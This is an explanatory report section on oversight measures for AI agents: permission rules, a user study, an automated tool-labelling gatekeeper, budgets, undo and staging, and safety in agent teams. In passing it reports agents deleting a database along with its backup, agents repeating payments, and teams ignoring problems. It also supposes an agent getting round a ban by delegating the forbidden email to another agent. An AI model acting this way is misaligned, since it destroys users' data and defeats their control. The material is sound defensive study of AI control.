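Permissions limit what an agent can do regardless of what it has learned. An agent without permission to delete files can't delete the only copy of anything, even if it has misunderstood something. This is the old principle of least privilege. The drawback is that the agent also has to stop and ask when it needs to delete one temporary file.

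Somebody also has to decide which permissions each job needs. Most systems express permissions in technical units such as commands, folders and web domains, which suits software engineers. Yan tested whether people outside the software industry could choose permissions better with rules about consequences. Users chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

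The experiment compared three designs. One group of participants approved or refused every action themselves. A second group had an AI reviewer, which let some actions through and referred the rest to them. A third group wrote the four rules in advance and then decided any actions the rules didn't settle.

All 113 participants supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant dealt with an inbox, a trip to the airport and the end of the trip. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other seven went beyond the tasks and included buying a $25 lounge pass and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

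| | Approve every action | AI reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excessive actions approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After adjustment, the share of excessive actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than for people who approved everything by hand. It was also 14.5 points lower than with the AI reviewer, but that difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed nearly all the necessary actions under every design, so the groups that blocked more excessive actions did not do so by refusing everything.

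The rules reduced the number of prompts, but writing them took time, and over 18 actions the saving was too small to distinguish from chance. The saving would presumably grow over weeks of use, since people would write the rules only once.

The rules failed mainly because most of them did not settle whether the assistant could act. Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". When the assistant asked, they usually agreed. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 and only 15 ran automatically.

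Sometimes "ask" was a sensible choice. A person who set "never" for spending money would have had no ride to the airport. But the assistant didn't need to read private information that day, so "never" would have stopped both of its attempts to do so without blocking anything the task required. For that setting, 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask", but they couldn't know in advance that the assistant wouldn't need the information.

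It isn't clear why people in this group approved so much. Stricter participants may have chosen "never", leaving more lenient people to answer the prompts. That can't explain the whole gap, because the 39.6% figure already includes every action that "never" rules blocked. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had already taken care of the matter. Yan found that all three groups felt about equally in control, including the one with the least protection.

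The count of excessive actions may also be too high. Everyone in the own-rules group whom the assistant asked about phoning the airport to confirm the flight said yes, as did 88% of those who approved everything by hand. A person who reads an accurate description of a call and agrees to it has arguably authorised it. Without the phone call, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, so the groups still differ.

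But participants' decisions did not always match what they had said before the task about how an assistant should handle various actions. In the own-rules group, 56 of the excessive actions that produced a prompt were ones the participant had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them.

The AI reviewer's results also suggest that the human decision is the weak point. The reviewer let 8 actions through and referred 10, including all seven excessive ones. Participants then approved nearly half of those excessive actions. If the system had refused all ten instead of asking, it would have blocked every excessive action but also three of the 11 necessary ones. The reviewer made each decision only once, before the study, so these results provide little evidence of how reliable such reviewers would be if run again.

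The experiment has further limits. No real money or messages were at stake, and the four categories were broad. Yan also put everyone in a late batch of recruits into the own-rules group, which weakens the randomisation, although the results were similar without those recruits.

### Can software apply the rules correctly?

In the experiment, Yan had decided beforehand which rule covered each action. A real system has to determine which rules apply to tools it has never seen. Yan built a system that does this by sitting between the agent and its tools. When the agent connects to a new tool, a language model reads the tool's name and description and labels its likely consequences. When the agent tries to use the tool, the system finds the matching rules and applies the strictest one.

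In a simulation of "never" rules, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised needless interruptions to 7%. Asking the user can't catch mistakes the model makes confidently. When the model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, its descriptions of what half of them did also varied between runs.

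These tests used honest descriptions, but a malicious tool could be falsely described as harmless. The system also gives each tool a single label, so a tool that can run any command on a computer has the same label whether it lists a folder or erases it. Yan concludes that such a system shouldn't serve as a security boundary on its own.

More specific rules might help people decide what to allow. If a user keeps approving messages to the same colleague, the system could suggest a rule that allows those messages but still asks about new recipients. The user would no longer have to approve each message to that colleague, but would have more rules to keep track of.

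### Budgets for money, tools and time

A budget limits how much an agent can use, so nobody has to judge each step. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec recommended recording the agreed scope in structured fields for the permitted tools, maximum cost and latest finishing time, so that software could enforce it. Every scope also had to include a timer. When it ran out, the model would stop until somebody confirmed a new scope.

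A spending limit stops large mistakes but not small ones. The $12 travel insurance and the $25 lounge pass in Yan's experiment together come to less than 1% of the $4,000 budget for the London trip. Only a rule about what the agent may buy would stop them. A limit on tool calls doesn't protect anything in particular either, since a single call can delete a database.

A budget can also stop an agent at a bad moment. If the trip had a budget of $1,500 and the agent spent $1,400 on flights, it would have to stop with no hotel booked. A timer that expires halfway through a database migration is worse. Before it starts, an agent therefore needs to check that the budget covers the whole job, or divide the job into parts so that it can stop safely after each one. OpenAI recommended planning for sudden interruptions, for example by saving a backup before any irreversible step and recording how to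 reverse what the model had done.

### Working where mistakes can be undone

A reversible environment lets the agent act freely because someone can undo its actions. With a staging copy, the operator duplicates a folder or database and gives the agent access only to the duplicate. When the agent finishes, a program lists the differences between the copy and the original. Someone reviews the list before the operator applies the changes to the original.

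Three of four agents mishandled the folder of junk and credentials. The list would have shown the owner the backup's deletion before it did any harm, without requiring a prompt for each file. After a long job, though, the list may run to thousands of lines, and few people will read all of it.

A copy also goes out of date. Suppose an agent spends an hour reorganising a copy of a shop's database while customers place 200 orders in the live one. Replacing the live database with the finished copy would lose those orders. The operator has to run the agent's tested steps again on the live database, which takes longer and may turn up problems that the copy did not have. Copying customer records also creates another place from which sensitive information can leak.

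An undo function avoids some of these problems by letting the agent work on the original while the system saves the earlier version of anything the agent changes. The saved version must be stored where the agent can't alter or delete it. PocketOS had a backup, but it was on a volume that the agent could delete along with the database.

Being able to undo an action reduces both the damage from mistakes and the need to ask questions. In the earlier calculation, an agent that was 95% sure of a request should ask first if the harm from a mistake would exceed 10. If undo reduces that harm from 200 to 5, the agent should go ahead without asking. Restraints usually make an agent slower or more passive, but undo gives it good reason to act faster and ask less.

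The benefit depends on somebody noticing the mistake in time. Suppose a mistake costs 5 if the user notices it while undo is still possible and 200 otherwise. If d is the chance that they notice, the average cost is

5d + 200(1 − d)

This is below 10 only if d is above about 97%. A 30-second undo button is therefore little help to someone who leaves an agent running overnight, but a Trash folder that keeps files for 30 days may be enough. The agent can improve the odds by clearly reporting what it changed.

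Restoring a database cannot undo actions that take effect outside the system, such as sending an email. The operator can hold outgoing messages for a while before sending them. Yan suggests a similar countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel, with the option of undoing the action afterwards. Holding messages is a drawback when someone is waiting for a reply.

Better tools can prevent some harm without slowing the agent or requiring it to be more careful. If the connection drops before an agent gets a reply to a payment request, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through and may pay again. Kovalenko and Redchych cite work by Li (2026) in which leading agents repeated a change in 56–74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. The remedy is an idempotency key, a unique code attached to each request so that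 the service ignores a second copy. Where the rate of duplicate changes had been 28%, the keys cut it to 4%.

The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, also lets tool makers label a tool as read-only or destructive. These labels are only hints under the standard. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a survey of 98,291 tools, which found that many had the labels but that the labels were too coarse to describe what a given call would do.

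### Who is responsible in a team of agents?

Agents increasingly delegate work to other agents, which may not be bound by the first agent's restrictions. OpenAI's 2025 rules required every agent given part of a task, and any agent it delegated to in turn, to stay within the original scope and obey any order to stop. The 2026 edition added that the model shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly, as Mowshowitz notes. For example, if a user forbids an agent to email customers, it shouldn't ask a second agent to email them.

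A team of agents can also behave worse than any of its members would alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., November 2026) compared teams with single agents on software and consulting tasks, and traced much of the difference in safety to diffusion of responsibility, which also occurs when people assume that somebody else will act. Agents in teams checked less, and when they found a problem they more often ignored it or passed it on.

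Adding agents to a team doesn't necessarily make up for each one checking less often. Suppose an agent working alone would check for a backup before deleting a folder 90% of the time, but each agent in a team of five would do so only 30% of the time. If the five decide independently, the chance that at least one of them checks is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, which is still lower than for the single agent.

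Srinivasan and colleagues found that neither group chats between agents nor having them criticise each other's work reliably helped. Neither measure settles which agent should act on a problem. Naming one agent as safety lead did help, as did having the coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the team. Either takes up some of the team's time, but probably less than having all five agents check everything. The lead's authority also needs limits, because an agent that can halt four others over a trivial doubt can keep the team from finishing the job.
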